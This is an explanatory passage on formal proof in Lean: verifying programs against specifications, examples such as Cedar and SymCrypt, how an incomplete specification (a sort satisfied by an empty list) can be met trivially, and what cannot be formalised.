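Formal proof can also show that a program does what its specification requires for every permitted input. The faulty function that returned only the larger solution of √(x + c) = x passed its tests, but nobody could prove it correct, because the specification would also cover the values of c that give two solutions. The Lean FRO's examples from industry include Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, and SymCrypt, Microsoft's library of cryptographic programs.

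A specification, like a translated theorem, can leave out a condition. If a specification only requires a sorting program to return a list in the right order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

Much other work has no formal statement that Lean could check. Nobody has formally defined what makes an explanation understandable to a pupil, or what makes a theorem worth proving. An engineer can prove in Lean that a bridge will stand if certain equations hold, but has to take measurements to find out whether those equations describe the actual bridge.
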